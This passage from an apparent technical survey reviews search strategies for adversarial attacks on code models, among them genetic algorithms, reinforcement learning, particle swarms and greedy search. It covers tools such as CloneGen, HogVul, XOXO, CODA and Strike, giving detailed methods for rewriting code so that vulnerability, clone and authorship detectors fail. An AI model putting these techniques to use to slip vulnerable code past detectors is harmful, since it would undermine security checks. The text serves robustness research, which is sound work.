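An attacker can also get scores from a substitute, a separate model trained to do the same job. Quiring and colleagues tried this with targeted attacks on the random forest. The search collected several programs that fooled the substitute and submitted the one with the highest score to the real classifier. This succeeded in 52% of cases, but each model had only three training files per programmer, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 77.3% above. *A Practical Black-box Attack on Source Code Authorship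 Identification Classifiers* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) bases its whole attack on a substitute because real systems may not reveal their scores.

Queries also have to be cheap. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) identifies running the target model as the most resource-intensive part of this kind of testing. Thousands of queries may be practical against a small classifier on the attacker's own computer, but may be too expensive against a commercial language model. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, finding the most likely author among 500 candidates took several rounds of prompts and cost about $1.58 per program with GPT-4o. A modest tree search with ten moves, 20 passes per move and five chains per pass could make 1,000 queries, which at that price would cost about $1,580 per program. The prompts also asked for an author and an explanation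 but no score, so the search would have had little to guide it.

Finally, the rewrites have to work on programs that other rewrites have already changed. Each random chain may apply five rewrites, so after every step the tool has to find the available sites again and output code that the next rewrite can parse. A mistake early in a chain carries over to every node below it, and catching it by testing would require compiling and running the program at the end of every random chain. If a language model writes the rewrites, as in Strike, a five-step chain could also need five calls to that model before the target model is queried.

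## Genetic algorithms, Markov chain sampling and reinforcement learning

Tree search builds chains forward from the original program. A genetic algorithm instead keeps several rewritten programs at once and makes new ones by altering and combining the best. Markov chain sampling changes one program in small random steps. Reinforcement learning trains a network to choose the next rewrite, so what it learns on one program can help on others.

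Each method needs a score to optimise. In several of the best-known experiments, that score does not come from the target model, which makes the algorithms hard to compare.

### Turning a chain into a genome

A genetic algorithm represents each candidate as a genome, a string of choices. In every generation it scores the candidates with a fitness function, picks good ones as parents, mixes their genomes (crossover) and makes small random changes (mutation).

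The simplest genome has one bit per site, as in the CloneGen tool of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose an attacker considers six sites in `countAbove`:

| Bit | Rewrite if the bit is 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the two initialisations |
| 2 | Convert the `for` loop |
| 3 | Invert the condition and exchange its branches |
| 4 | Insert a dead line after the initialisations |
| 5 | Insert a dead line at the start of the loop body |
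| 6 | Insert a dead line before the `return` |

The parents 110000 and 001011, cut after the third bit, produce the children 110011 and 001000. The first child has swapped initialisations, a converted loop and two dead lines. A mutation might then flip its third bit, which would invert the condition as well. These six rewrites don't interfere with one another, so every string of six bits describes a program the tool can build.

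No bit can stand for unrolling the `while` loop that bit 2 creates. A variable-length list of rewrites can include that step, but crossover can then break the list. Take two parents and cut both after the first step:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | Convert the loop | Unroll the `while` loop | Swap the initialisations |
| Parent B | Invert the condition | Swap the initialisations | Insert a dead line |
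| Child 1 | Convert the loop | Swap the initialisations | Insert a dead line |
| Child 2 | Invert the condition | Unroll the `while` loop | Swap the initialisations |

Child 2 has no `while` loop to unroll. The tool can discard the child, replace the unrolling step, or skip it. Discarding the child saves a query but biases the search against chains whose steps depend on each other. Skipping the step leaves it in the genome with no effect, although a later mutation could make it work by restoring the loop conversion before it.

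A step can also still apply, but in the wrong place. For example, "invert the first `if`" refers to the comparison with `limit` in the original method, but to the dead `if (false)` in a child that has inherited one at the top.

### CloneGen's four strategies

CloneGen has four strategies for choosing among its 15 operators.

The random strategy sets each bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability and produces one variant per program.

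The genetic strategy measures fitness by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original text into the variant. It therefore searches for the variant whose text differs most from the original, regardless of how a clone detector classifies it.

The Markov chain Monte Carlo strategy looks for code that is hard to predict. In the usual form of this method, the search proposes a small random change and accepts it if the objective improves. If the objective gets worse by d, the search still accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a constant, so it can leave a dead end. With d = 0.2 and T = 0.5, it accepts 67% of the time. CloneGen's objective comes from an n-gram model, which estimates how likely each piece of code is, given the few pieces before it:

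H(s) = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(sᵢ | the preceding pieces).

CloneGen can replace the constant 10 with `(5+2.5+2.5)`, which scores high because few programmers would write it. Ordinary code such as `i < n` scores low.

The reinforcement-learning strategy trains an agent, a neural network that receives an encoding of the current program and chooses one of the 15 operators. The agent then receives a reward and chooses again. The rewards are:

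- 10 points if a clone detector no longer recognises the new program as a clone of the original, which ends the attempt;
- otherwise, minus 0.5 times the similarity between the new text and the text one step earlier, so a step that changes nothing costs the full half point;
- a further penalty for inserting junk code, which grows each time the agent does it.

Suppose the agent converts the loop of `countAbove`, leaving the text 90% similar, then swaps the initialisations, leaving it 95% similar, and then evades the detector by inverting the condition. Its total reward is −0.45 − 0.475 + 10 = 9.075. Zhang and colleagues train the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises the probability of choices that led to high rewards. PPO limits how much each update can change the network, so the network can learn several times from the same batch of attempts.

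Only the reinforcement learning strategy uses the output of a detector, TextLSTM, which the researchers built to compare programs as plain text. If the agent beats the genetic strategy, the reason may be its learning algorithm or the feedback it gets on which variants worked. Using TextLSTM's output as the genetic strategy's fitness would separate these two explanations.

### What CloneGen found

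Zhang and colleagues rewrote 52,000 C programs from the OJClone dataset with each strategy. They tested TextLSTM and two published detectors: ASTNN, which reads small syntax trees for individual statements, and TBCCD, which combines the syntax tree with the program's words. They then retrained all three on the original data plus new variants, a quarter of them from each strategy. The table shows F1 scores before and after retraining.

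| Test programs | Hours to generate | TextLSTM | ASTNN | TBCCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.991 / 0.995 | 0.977 / 0.979 | 0.990 / 0.983 |
| Random | 0.88 | 0.882 / 0.989 | 0.701 / 0.920 | 0.891 / 0.961 |
| Genetic | 4.33 | 0.666 / 0.952 | 0.592 / 0.879 | 0.739 / 0.949 |
| Markov chain | 20.70 | 0.877 / 0.989 | 0.676 / 0.897 | 0.908 / 0.961 |
| Reinforcement learning | 168 | 0.502 / 0.941 | 0.530 / 0.867 | 0.863 / 0.872 |

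Reinforcement learning was the most effective strategy against TextLSTM, whose predictions it had trained on, and against ASTNN, which it had never queried. The genetic strategy was more effective than reinforcement learning against TBCCD, although it used no feedback and took 4 hours instead of a week. The Markov chain strategy was little better than random choice, and worse against TBCCD, which suggests that unpredictable code does little to fool these detectors.

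Even the genetic strategy's lead over random may have little to do with search. In a separate test, the researchers skipped the search and applied every junk-code, constant-rewriting and comment-deleting operator wherever it fitted. TextLSTM scored 0.691, close to its 0.666 against the genetic strategy. It scored 0.890 when they did the same with renaming and the operators for loops, branches and statement order. ASTNN and TBCCD scored higher against this blanket rewriting than against the genetic strategy, at 0.675 and 0.860.

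In the main result, 40.1% of the rewritten clones evaded ASTNN, 32.9% evaded TBCCD and 44.2% evaded TextLSTM. Each figure is one minus the detector's recall. Zhang and colleagues credit all three to reinforcement learning, but the TBCCD figure matches their results for the genetic strategy. With reinforcement learning, only 12.9% of the clones evaded TBCCD.

The other two figures probably understate the attack. The F1 score for a single class must lie between its precision and recall, but against reinforcement learning TextLSTM had a precision of 0.607, a recall of 0.558 and an F1 of only 0.502. This can happen if the scores are averages over clone pairs and non-clone pairs. With 52,000 pairs of each type, the three scores are consistent with TextLSTM classifying about 22% of one type correctly and 90% of the other. The weaker type is presumably the clones, since the attack was disguising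 them, so about 78% of them would have evaded TextLSTM. The same calculation gives about 78% for ASTNN. TBCCD's scores fit the ordinary F1 formula.

After retraining, 13.2% of the reinforcement-learning variants still evaded ASTNN by the published measure, or about 22% of the clones by the calculation above. Against TBCCD, the rate was 15.8%, slightly higher than before retraining, whereas the genetic strategy's evasion rate fell from 32.9% to 2.9%. Retraining therefore largely stopped the variants found using edit distance, but not those found by reinforcement learning. These are small detectors from 2021 or earlier, so the percentages are not estimates for current models.

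### Genetic search with the model's score as fitness

Applis, Panichella and Marang (2023), in *Searching for Quality*, ran a genetic algorithm whose fitness does depend on the target model, code2vec, which they treated as a black box. Their genome is a list of pairs, each made up of a node in the original syntax tree and one of seven rewrites:

- wrap an expression in `if(true)`;
- wrap it in the `else` branch of an `if(false)`;
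- wrap it in an identity lambda, a small function that returns its input;
- add a neutral element, such as `+ 0`;
- add an unused variable;
- rename a variable;
- rename a parameter.

The set of rewrites does not include loop conversion or statement reordering. Most of its rewrites only add code around a node, so a rewrite in a list seldom depends on an earlier one, and crossover rarely makes a list invalid.

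The population has ten lists of rewrites. To choose a parent, the algorithm draws four lists at random and takes the best. Crossover swaps entries at random positions, and if one list is longer, it keeps its extra entries. Each child then has a 50% chance of mutating. Four out of five mutations add rewrites, up to a limit of 20 per list, and the rest delete one. The ten best lists among the parents and children form the next generation.

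The fitness is the change in code2vec's F1 score. Applis and colleagues define it for a single program and count 14,000 runs on that basis. But they also say they apply each change to all 350 programs in their sample, and their total computing time of about 400 hours is enough for only about a hundred four-hour runs. The experiment therefore appears to search for one list of rewrites that lowers code2vec's F1 score across the whole sample, rather than a separate attack on each program.

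Both searches had a limit of 360 minutes per run. The genetic search also stopped after eight generations without improvement, and most runs ended after about four hours. Running the model took up nearly all of the time. Scoring a population took two to ten minutes, while crossover and mutation took under ten seconds.

After 15 generations, the genetic search had lowered F1 from 0.50 to 0.40, while random search had lowered it to 0.47. Each search ran ten times, and a randomly chosen genetic run had about a 99% chance of lowering F1 more than a random-search run. However, the drop in F1 was nearly proportional to the number of rewrites, so the genetic search may have done better partly because its chains were longer.

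The most common rewrites in the winning lists were `if(true)` and the identity lambda, and the least common was renaming a variable. Code2vec reads paths between the leaves of the syntax tree. `if(true)` adds six nodes to that tree and the identity lambda adds five, while renaming adds none. Applis and colleagues conclude that structure matters more than names for this model. But an entry in their genome records which variable to rename and not the new name, so the search could not look for a damaging name.

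Three of their experiments failed. In one, they searched for short lists of rewrites that did a lot of damage by adding the two goals into a single score. Each extra rewrite increased both the damage and the penalty for length, so the score hardly changed and the search drifted as if at random. In another, they tried to raise F1 instead of lowering it. The sample has about 680 methods, so perfecting the prediction for one of them adds only about 0.15 percentage points, and the same list makes other predictions worse.

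The third failure is harder to explain. Applis and colleagues repeated the search with a different metric, mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the correct name in the model's list of guesses. This search did no better than random, whether it was trying to raise or lower the metric. Some lists of rewrites did have a large effect on mean reciprocal rank, because the runs that lowered F1 had raised it from 0.56 to 0.68. The researchers suspect that the cause was either their search or code2vec's training, which had used only F1.

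### A particle swarm that mostly renames

*HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, AAAI-26, 2026) combines renaming with structural rewrites to attack vulnerability detectors. It uses particle swarm optimisation, in which candidates, called particles, move through the search space guided by what has worked for the group.

Each of the 20 particles is a list of new names, one for each variable in the program. A particle has a velocity for each variable, which combines three influences: its previous velocity, a pull towards the best names it has found itself, and a pull towards the best names any particle has found. Suppose one particle has renamed `count` to `total`, and another lowered the detector's confidence further by using `tally`. The first particle then becomes more likely to switch to `tally`. Names aren't numbers, so the attack converts the velocity v into a probability of changing the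 name:

1 / (1 + e^(−v)).

A velocity of 0 gives a 50% chance and a velocity of 2 gives about 88%.

A separate search, not the swarm, chooses structural rewrites. The attack switches to this search after two iterations without a drop in the detector's confidence, and passes along the best names so far. The search counts the constructs in the program and picks one at random, with extra weight for control flow. If it counts one `for` loop, two comparisons and one increment in `countAbove`, the loop's weight of 1.8 gives it a 1.8 / (1.8 + 2 + 1) = 37.5% chance of being picked, instead of 25%. The search then applies the rewrite where hiding the code changes the model's answer most.

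The appendices to *HogVul* (2026) list the six control-flow rewrites. They convert `for` loops to `while` loops and back, `else if` to a nested `else` and back, `switch` to `else if` branches, and `do` loops to `while` loops. All six have the same form as CloneGen's rules, so they need the same safety conditions. The weight of 1.8 worked best of the seven tested, and weights of 2.5 or more lowered the success rate.

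Across three datasets and three models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5), HogVul succeeded on 87.5% of inputs on average. ALERT, which only renames identifiers, averaged 61.1%, and DIP, which only inserts dead code, averaged 62.2%. With 30,000 queries each on the Devign dataset, HogVul attacked 436 programs and fooled the detector on 88% of them, while ALERT attacked 76 and fooled it on 66%. SLODA, a statement-level attack, succeeded more often than HogVul against CodeBERT on Devign, at 91.5% to 87.8%.

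HogVul has more kinds of rewrite than ALERT or DIP, so its lead over them doesn't show that a swarm is a good way to search. Yang and colleagues compare the swarm with a genetic algorithm, greedy search and a Markov chain method only by plotting their search paths and measuring how similar the final candidates are. The swarm's candidates ended up most similar, which shows that the particles converged, but they could have converged on a mediocre program. Random sampling from HogVul's own names and rewrites, with the same number of queries, would have been a useful baseline. The target models date from 2020 and 2021, so the success rates may not carry over to current ones.

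### CodeMorph and the genetic label

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMorph*, rewrite benchmark programs to make memorised answers less useful, because a language model may have seen the programs during training, which inflates its score. A GPT-4 model carries out 26 kinds of rewrite in six categories, including converting loops, splitting loops, reordering statements, adding junk loops and moving a condition into its own function. They accept a rewrite only if the result compiles and at least two of three other language models judge it equivalent, and they then checked the programs by hand.

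The paper describes its method for selecting rewrites as based on a genetic algorithm, but the method has no population or crossover. It keeps a single program and applies one rewrite at a time, up to 15. The score is the program's similarity to the original, half from edit distance and half from a plagiarism detector, and a rewrite is kept if the similarity doesn't go up. The search uses no feedback from the model under test.

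The method chooses the next category by Boltzmann selection, borrowed from genetic algorithms. Category i has probability proportional to e^(gᵢ/T), where gᵢ is how much the category lowered the similarity when last used, and T is 2. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, so the gains are small compared with T, and the choice among categories is close to random. If one category gained 0.3 and the other five gained nothing, its probability is 18.9%, compared with 16.7% for an even choice. Rewrites in small categories are chosen more often than they would be in a random choice among all 26 rewrites. Loop conversion, for example, comes up about 8% of the time instead of 4%.

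The target was StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter code model, completing missing lines in files from its own training data. Single rewrites had little effect, as its completions were still 94.3% correct after each of the 26 was applied separately to one Python and one Go program. Chains of rewrites lowered accuracy by an average of 24.67% over 100 files in five languages. Compared with choosing rewrites at random, the selection method made the programs about 7% less similar to the originals and cut accuracy by a further 15% on average, but this comparison covered only 20 Python and 20 Go files. Much of the gain may come from rejecting rewrites that raise similarity, if the random baseline accepted them.

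### When a population should beat random sampling

Of these four studies, only the one by Applis and colleagues compares a population-based search with random search on the same model under the same time limit. The genetic search did better, but the conditions suited it because its fitness score was averaged over hundreds of methods, so almost every useful rewrite changed the score a little. An attack on a single program may get no such signal until it succeeds.

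Suppose a program has 20 sites, each either rewritten or not, and the model fails only if all 20 are rewritten. Random sampling that rewrites each site with probability one half succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ queries, or about one in a million. The performance of a guided search depends on how informative the score is before all 20 sites are rewritten.

- If every rewrite lowers the model's confidence, the attacker can try the sites one at a time and finish in 20 queries. The greedy search in *XOXO* relies on combinations lowering confidence steadily in this way, and a population would only waste queries.
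- If the rewrites work in ten pairs, and confidence falls only when both members of a pair are present, trying single rewrites shows no change at any site and the search stops. An evolutionary search can still make progress. Let it keep one program, flip each of the 20 bits with probability 1/20, and accept the result if the score is no worse. The chance of completing a particular missing pair and changing nothing else is at least (1/20)² × (19/20)¹⁸, or about 1 in 1,000. Adding up the waits for all ten pairs gives at most about 3,000 queries on average.
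- If confidence stays the same until all 20 rewrites are present, the evolutionary search has nothing to select on and loses its advantage over random sampling.

In the paired case a single program is enough, so the advantage comes from keeping partial successes and changing them by more than one rewrite at a time. A population helps if some partial successes can't be developed into full ones, because the search can continue from another. Crossover helps if different candidates contain different pairs, but it can split a pair. If candidates are stored as lists of rewrites, it can also separate a rewrite from the earlier one that created the place where it applies.

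The choice of method also depends on the query budget. Applis and colleagues scored about 150 lists in 15 generations, and HogVul's swarm evaluates at most 400 candidates (20 iterations of 20 particles). If one rewrite is enough to fool the model, ten random chains will nearly always find it, and by then a genetic algorithm will hardly have finished scoring its first generation. Population methods are most useful when the model returns confidence scores, only a few particular combinations fool it, and the budget is hundreds of queries or more.

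Genetic algorithms are a poor fit for coding agents for now, because an agent can fail on a variant by chance and the algorithm would then breed from that variant. Running the agent 20 times on each variant would reduce this error, but testing 150 candidates would then take 3,000 runs for a single task.

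## Greedy and staged search

A genetic algorithm uses many of its queries on candidates that it later discards. Greedy methods need fewer queries because they keep a rewrite as soon as it looks useful, but an early choice can lead the search away from a combination that would have worked.

### Greedy search, hill climbing and beam search

A greedy search tries each available rewrite on the current program, applies the one with the best score, and repeats from the result. Hill climbing does the same but stops when no single rewrite improves the score. Beam search tries every available rewrite on several programs at each step and keeps the best w results, where w is the beam width. Hooda and colleagues, for example, kept five programs per round.

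In the example where an attacker disguises Alice's `countAbove` as Bob's work, Bob's score has to rise from 0.10 to above 0.50. Swapping the initialisations alone raises it to 0.14, and inverting the condition alone raises it to 0.12. Converting the loop changes nothing unless the attacker also unrolls it. Hill climbing swaps the initialisations, then inverts the condition, and stops at 0.16 because converting the loop still adds nothing.

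A beam of width 2 also drops the converted program after the first step. At the second step, however, it keeps the swapped and inverted program (0.16) and the swapped and converted program (0.14). At the third step, it unrolls the loop in the swapped and converted program and reaches 0.53. The search must remove duplicates for this to work, because it reaches the swapped and inverted program in two different orders, and the two copies would otherwise fill the beam.

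### Whether single rewrites give a search anything to follow

Quiring and colleagues say they chose tree search over hill climbing because a single rewrite may not change the classifier's score, but their evaluation doesn't include a hill-climbing attack for comparison.

The argument is strongest for their random forest, whose score changes only when a tree changes its vote. A neural network's confidence varies continuously, so almost any edit that changes the network's input also changes its confidence a little. The score may still not change after an edit if the network returns only a label, or if the score comes from comparing generated text with a reference.

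*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* raises a different objection to following the score. A greedy attack can end in a local optimum, a program that no single rewrite improves although a better one exists several rewrites away. One of the attacks it criticises is CARROT, which uses hill climbing to choose new names and dead code. Gradients and changes in the model's prediction guide each step, but they can lead the search in a bad direction.

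### Greedy Cayley Graph Search

*XOXO* defends the greedy approach with its test on pairs, in which two rewrites that each lowered the model's confidence tended to lower it further together. Let α(c) be the confidence on program c, and let g₁ and g₂ be the two rewrites. The claim, which the researchers call monotonicity in model confidence, is

α(g₂(g₁(c))) ≤ the smaller of α(g₁(c)) and α(g₂(c)).

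For a classifier, α is the probability of the correct label. For a model that generates text, it is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's own output.

Their search walks a graph in which each point is a sequence of rewrites and each line adds or undoes one rewrite. Only a rewrite and its own reversal cancel out, so the graph is an infinite tree. The cube for the three on/off rewrites of `countAbove` is this tree with all the points that give the same program merged.

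The search has two phases, which it repeats until it succeeds or runs out of queries.

1. It draws a random sample of single rewrites, applies each to the original program, and records the confidence. If one of them already fools the model, the attack is over.
2. It sorts all the rewrites measured so far from the lowest confidence to the highest. It then applies them to the program one after another in that order, skipping any that conflict with earlier ones, and queries the model after each addition.

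Suppose a detector has a confidence of 0.97 in its label for `countAbove`, and the first phase gives these invented results:

| Renaming | Confidence |
|---|---|
| `limit` to `bound` | 0.85 |
| `limit` to `cap` | 0.88 |
| `count` to `total` | 0.90 |
| `n` to `size` | 0.93 |

The second phase renames `limit` to `bound`, skips `cap` because `limit` already has a new name, and adds `total`. If the model still answers correctly, the phase adds `size`.

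The second phase adds rewrites in the order set by the first phase and keeps each one without checking whether the confidence has fallen, so a flat score doesn't stop it. If a model failed only when all of 20 compatible rewrites were present, this search would test each one alone, then add them one at a time, and succeed after about 40 queries, whereas hill climbing would stop at the start. The search fails in other cases, for example when one rewrite cancels the effect of another. It also can't use a rewrite that has no site in the original program, such as unrolling the loop in `countAbove`, because the first phase can't measure its effect.

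The researchers only replaced identifiers, so missing sites weren't a problem. They explain that names offer a larger search space than control-flow changes and finer control over the size of an edit. Their test on pairs left out rewrites that have no effect on their own, so it doesn't address the objection from Quiring and colleagues.

On two classification tasks, the search beat four other renaming attacks against CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5+. It fooled vulnerability detectors on 93% to 98% of functions, compared with 74% to 87% for RNNS, the next-best attack. On clone detection it succeeded on 64% to 72% of pairs, compared with 43% to 47% for RNNS. Part of this lead may come from the candidate names, which the search took from the detectors' training data. Successful chains against CodeBERT changed an average of two names in vulnerability detection and four in clone detection, so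 the model's confidence had to keep falling for only a few steps.

An optional warm-up measures which replacement names lower the model's confidence across many programs. When the warm-up used 1,100 set-aside programs, the attack's success rate on vulnerability detection rose to between 97% and 99.9%. Evidently the same few names work on many programs, and a greedy search can use this regularity. The warm-up took about 1.4 to 1.7 million queries per model, so it is worthwhile only for an attacker with many programs to disguise.

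### CODA and its reference programs

*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* introduced the CODA attack in 2023. CODA uses structural rewrites to make a program look more like programs with another label. It doesn't use the score to choose these rewrites, so flat scores don't affect the choice.

The attack first gets the target model's second most likely label for the program under attack. It then samples 256 training programs that the model correctly gives that label and keeps the 64 most similar to the program under attack as reference programs. The comparison replaces every name with a placeholder, so it depends mostly on structure.

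CODA has 20 structural rules in four categories:

| Category | Forms it exchanges | Example in `countAbove` |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | `for` and `while` loops | The loop over `i` |
| Branch | `if`/`else` and separate `if` statements | The choice between `hit = 1` and `hit = 0` |
| Calculation | Short and long forms of arithmetic | `count += hit` and `count = count + hit` |
| Constant | A constant and a variable that holds it | `hit = 1` and `hit = one`, after `int one = 1;` |

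The branch rule turns the body of the example into:

```java
if (values[i] > limit) { hit = 1; }
if (!(values[i] > limit)) { hit = 0; }
```

This is safe because setting `hit` doesn't affect the condition. The same change would be wrong in `if (x > 0) x = 0; else x = 1;`. If `x` starts at 5, the original sets it to 0, but the rewritten version sets it to 0 and then to 1.

CODA applies each rule with a probability that depends on the reference programs. If they contain 30 `for` loops and 90 `while` loops, it converts each `for` loop in the attacked program to a `while` loop with a probability of 75%. It builds 64 variants this way and keeps the one most similar to the reference programs on average. In the renaming stage, it replaces the program's names with names from the reference programs, starting with the pairs closest in meaning, and queries the model after each replacement.

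One example is a bubble sort that CodeBERT correctly labelled as sorting with 96.52% confidence. The reference program, which checks whether a number is a palindrome, uses `while` loops and the names `t` and `len`. After CODA converted the sort's `for` loops to `while` loops and gave it those two names, CodeBERT labelled it as a palindrome check with 90.88% confidence. CARROT and ALERT, which uses a genetic search over names, both failed on this program.

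Across five classification tasks, CODA fooled CodeBERT on 73.0% of programs on average, GraphCodeBERT on 73.6% and CodeT5 on 71.0%. CARROT averaged between 34% and 43%, and ALERT between 38% and 47%. CODA also made fewer calls to the model. The other attacks still found some failures that it missed. CARROT was the only attack to succeed on 7.5% of the programs, and ALERT was the only one to succeed on 2.9%, compared with 30.7% for CODA.

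These models date from 2020 and 2021. The method also needs labelled training programs, so it doesn't apply to tasks such as summarization.

### Strike's search

Strike, the attack by Duan and colleagues, combines proposals from a language model with a greedy search. Its stages are dead-code insertion, control structure replacement, statement reordering and renaming. Each stage starts from the best program from the previous stage, and the attack stops at the first variant that makes the model fail.

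The three structural stages work in the same way.

1. A parser divides the program into blocks, which are either simple statements or control structures such as loops and conditions. Where blocks are nested, Strike uses only the innermost ones.
2. A language model receives one block and an instruction, for example to reorder only independent statements, and returns ten versions of the block. The default is OpenChat-3.5, an open model that runs locally.
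3. Strike discards duplicates and versions that don't parse. It keeps the five that are most similar to the original block according to CodeBERT's internal representation.
4. The search puts these versions into the full program and queries the target model.

Taken literally, the rule about innermost blocks prevents Strike from converting the `for` loop in `countAbove`, because the loop contains an `if`. Control structure replacement could change only the `if`.

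The search in step 4 keeps one best program and tests up to three new variants of it at a time. If any of them lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer, the best variant becomes the new starting point and the batch limit returns to three. After two batches in a row without improvement, the search tests up to two variants at a time, and after two more it tests one. If two further batches fail, the stage ends. A stage therefore ends after at most twelve failures in a row (3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1), or earlier if it runs out of proposals.

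Only one program survives each batch, so this width differs from that of a beam. The structural stages use hill climbing and drop any rewrite that doesn't improve the score by itself. They would therefore miss the combinations that Quiring and colleagues warned about, unless a single proposal contained the whole combination.

Strike's renaming search is more tolerant of unhelpful steps. It samples 256 programs from the public part of the benchmark and collects the names in the 32 that least resemble the attacked program. For each name in the attacked program, it keeps the 30 most similar candidates. At every step, it tests all the candidates for every name it hasn't yet changed and applies the best one, even if the score doesn't improve. It stops after two steps in a row without improvement.

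### Success rates and two caveats

Duan and colleagues attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 and compared Strike with four earlier attacks. ITGen uses a statistical model to choose names that are likely to work, and BeamAttack, from Du and colleagues, uses a beam search over names. Some of the attacks couldn't run on every task. The table shows average success rates over the three models.

| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarization |
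|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 35.50% | 98.54% | 73.51% |
| CODA | 24.55% | 93.32% | – |
| ITGen | 20.65% | – | – |
| ALERT | 17.85% | Just over 60% | 48.44% |
| BeamAttack | 14.16% | – | 37.26% |

Strike's lead over the best competitor was statistically significant for every combination of task and model. Its variants counted as successes only if they passed the static checks on behaviour.

The figure for vulnerability detection is poor evidence of how well the search works, because the detectors were weak. They classified only about 64% of unmodified functions correctly, and even CODA fooled them on more than nine in ten of the ones they got right. With CodeBERT as the target, Strike turned 99.23% of correct "vulnerable" answers into "benign" and 98.50% of correct "benign" answers into "vulnerable", so the detectors weren't simply falling back on one label.

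An attack on summarization counts as successful when the summary's BLEU-4 score is zero, but an accurate summary worded differently from the reference can also score zero. The models' average scores before the attack were only about 19 to 20 out of 100, so many summaries probably had little overlap with the reference to begin with. If a summary shares only one four-word run with the reference, changing one word in that run brings the score to zero.

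Clone detection is the most informative of the three tasks because the models were right on more than 96% of the original pairs. Strike failed on almost two thirds of them. Widening the search brought only small gains against CodeBERT and in some cases took two to four times as many queries. This suggests that slightly larger batches wouldn't help much, but keeping several programs or undoing earlier choices might still help.

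Success rates also vary between laboratories. For clone detection, the CODA paper reported 44.65% against CodeBERT and 42.07% against CodeT5. Those two results would give an average of 28.9% over three models even if CODA had never fooled the third, CodeGPT, but Duan and colleagues measured an average of 24.55%. Each group trained its own target models, which may explain the gap. The gap is about as large as some of the differences between attacks in the table.

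The comparison also doesn't show how much of Strike's success comes from its search, because Strike uses different rewrites and names from the other attacks. Duan and colleagues also don't report a run that picks at random from the same proposals. Replacing OpenChat-3.5 with GPT-5-nano as the language model that writes the proposals raised success against CodeGPT from 66.31% to 70.97% on summarization but lowered it from 98.82% to 91.54% on vulnerability detection.

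Two newer targets, StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, were no more resistant. Strike fooled the Qwen model on 99.96% of the functions it had labelled correctly, but these were only 61.86% of the test set. Both models are much smaller than those behind today's coding assistants, so the results don't show how well Strike would work against the larger models.

### What a fixed order gives up

A fixed order of stages greatly reduces the number of possible chains. For example, six different rewrites, two from each of the three structural stages, can be chained in 6! = 720 orders, but Strike's stage order allows only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them.

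Most of that reduction loses nothing if the rewrites don't interfere. The loss comes from rewrites that create or remove sites for each other. Strike's order suits some of these interactions. If a loop body ends with `count++`, converting the loop to a `while` loop puts `i++` directly after it, and the reordering stage can then swap the two. But dead code can restrict later stages. If the first stage adds `int spare = count;` after `int count = 0;`, the reordering stage has to keep those two lines in that order. Strike's order also rules out adding dead code to a structure that only exists after the second stage.

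A second loss comes from never revising a choice. Suppose that one line of dead code lowers the model's confidence to 0.80 and a second lowers it to 0.82, but only the second works well with a later loop conversion. Strike keeps the first line and can't go back. CODA has the same weakness because it doesn't return to its structural rewrites after renaming. The CODA paper lists the lack of backtracking as a limitation and suggests further rounds when the first one fails.

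In return, the staged search looks for new names for only one program instead of for every possible structure. Duan and colleagues explain their order as a progression from low-risk insertions to more complex changes, but they don't report testing a different order or a second round. The order doesn't matter when the first stage succeeds. In one BigCloneBench example, Strike fooled the detector during dead-code insertion, on a pair where all four other attacks had failed.

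### Retraining on the results

Both groups also used their adversarial programs as extra training data. They attacked half of the test set to produce training examples, then tested the retrained models on successful attacks from the other half. Models retrained with CODA's examples corrected 73.95% of the failures found by CODA, and 62% to 66% of those found by CARROT and ALERT. Accuracy on ordinary programs hardly changed.

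On Strike's vulnerability variants, models retrained with Strike's examples were right 68.62% of the time, compared with 55.36% for models retrained with CODA's examples and 50.84% for those retrained with ALERT's. The gains for summarization were small.

These tests used a fixed set of adversarial programs, so they don't measure how well the retrained models would resist a new search. *XOXO* retrained vulnerability detectors on examples from its own renaming attack, then ran the search again. The attack still succeeded on 99.35% of functions with CodeBERT, 99.93% with GraphCodeBERT and 87.42% with CodeT5+.

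## How search cost grows with chain length

An attacker searching for a chain has to query the target model and produce and check candidate programs. If the target is a coding agent, each query also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to attempt a whole task before the attacker learns anything. As chains get longer, some of these demands grow much faster than others.

### Queries for each search method

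Let b be the number of rewrites available at each step, counting every site and every new name as a separate option, and let k be the length of the chain. The table gives the number of queries needed to attack one program if no candidate succeeds before the end of the search.

| Search | Queries | Example with b = 20 and k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | bᵏ | 3,200,000 |
| Greedy | b × k | 100 |
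| Beam of width w | b + w × b × (k − 1) | 420 for w = 5 |
| Tree search | moves × passes per move × chains per pass | 500 for 5 moves, 20 passes and 5 chains |
| Genetic | population × generations | 150 for 10 candidates and 15 generations |

The first step extends only the original program, which takes 20 queries. Each of the other four steps extends the five programs in the beam, which takes 100 queries.

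Doubling the chain length to ten steps raises the exhaustive count to about 10 trillion. The greedy count rises to 200, the beam search count to 920 and the tree search count, with one move per step, to 1,000. The genetic algorithm's formula doesn't include the chain length k, but a population usually needs more generations to build longer chains.

The greedy search in *XOXO* needs even fewer queries for long chains because it measures each rewrite alone only once. With 20 rewrites, it can reach a chain of 20 steps in 40 queries, while an ordinary greedy search would need 400. The saving depends on each rewrite having roughly the same effect after others have changed the program.

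All these counts are upper limits, because a search stops when it succeeds. If a greedy attack tries 20 options per step for up to five steps, succeeds at the second step on 80% of programs, and fails on the rest, it averages 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52 queries per program. Allowing longer chains adds queries only on the programs that shorter chains didn't break.

### New names make each step expensive

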